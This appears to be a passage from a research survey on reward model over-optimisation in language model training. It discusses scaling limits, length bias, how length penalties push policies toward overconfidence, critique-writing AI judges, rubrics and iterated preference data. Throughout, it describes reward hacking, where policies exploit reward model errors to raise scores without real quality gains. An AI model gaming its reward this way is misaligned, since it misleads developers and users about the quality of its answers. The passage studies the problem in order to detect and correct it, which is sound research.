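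Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. The drift penalty was less useful than its usual justification suggests, because it acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

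More recent work estimates how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true reward that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Whichever of log M and K is smaller holds back the improvement. Developers should therefore let the policy drift further as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

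The researchers tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, plain log M explained 99.0%, and a formula proportional to M explained only 57.1%. This suggests that returns diminish quickly, though the exact curve is less certain. If the improvement is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

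Neither study used human labels. A gold model fitted to labellers' choices contains the errors they share, so if labellers favour longer answers, it gives those answers higher scores. A policy that exploits this preference can keep raising its gold-model score, so these curves leave out the damage from shared errors.

### Penalising length

The most direct remedy for length bias is to subtract from the reward for every extra token. In the 60% example, taking 0.41 off the longer answer's reward makes the two rewards equal again. But the right penalty varies by prompt, since some questions need long answers, and the penalty can have side effects.

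Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with and without a length penalty, repeating each run with four random seeds. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The model had apparently started to raise its reward through overconfidence instead of length.

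Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, such as a standard benchmark, can distinguish a successful correction from one that merely moves the bias elsewhere, even if the testers know every answer's true quality. After the correction, the policy shifts to new answers, and the fixed set doesn't show how the reward model will score them. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm success, though some of the corrections may well work. To find out, they recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting models, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers.

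Fein and colleagues' alternative changes the reward model's internal numbers. They find the direction in which these numbers differ between padded and concise correct answers, and remove that component before the model computes its score. This correction takes little effort. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to ordinary requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Win rates adjusted for length improved for four of the five models. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

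### Assistance, rubrics and fresh comparisons

An AI model could help a labeller by pointing out that things do have weight on the Moon. Such help works only if the model's criticism is sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that write a critique before choosing the better answer. Even among strong models, roughly 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. Because there are only two options, a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, and training that rewards only the verdict reinforces the bad reason too.

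Wang and colleagues then also rewarded judges whose main criticisms matched those people had written, and the judges' verdicts on new pairs became more accurate. This is decent evidence for collecting reasons as well as choices. However, the method counts a critique as flawed when it differs from the human one, so a judge isn't rewarded for finding a mistake that people missed. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance for evaluators hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind labellers most need help with.

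Written rubrics, which list what a good answer must do, can direct labellers' attention to accuracy and away from length. Labellers with a detailed protocol tend to agree more, but they can agree and still share an error. A written standard also has no effect unless somebody checks answers against it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Lamparth and colleagues' proof also covers rewards based on rubrics, so developers still need to examine what the policy writes after training.

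Collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers is the best-supported remedy for the reward model's own errors. It fixed the endless rallies in Pong and improved Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. If the policy starts giving a strange kind of answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly, labellers will see and reject it.

Labellers won't reject an answer for a fault they all miss or enjoy, and repeated rounds of training can compound the error. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, β is 1, and developers use each round's policy as the next round's reference model. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds of the longer one grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. The policy gives it 60% of the time after one round and 98% after ten, the same as after a single round at β = 0.1. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning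 via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) proposes keeping the mix of features that people originally preferred fixed from round to round to prevent this growth. In its tests, this shortened answers more than a length penalty did, but the method also preserves any bias the first labellers had.
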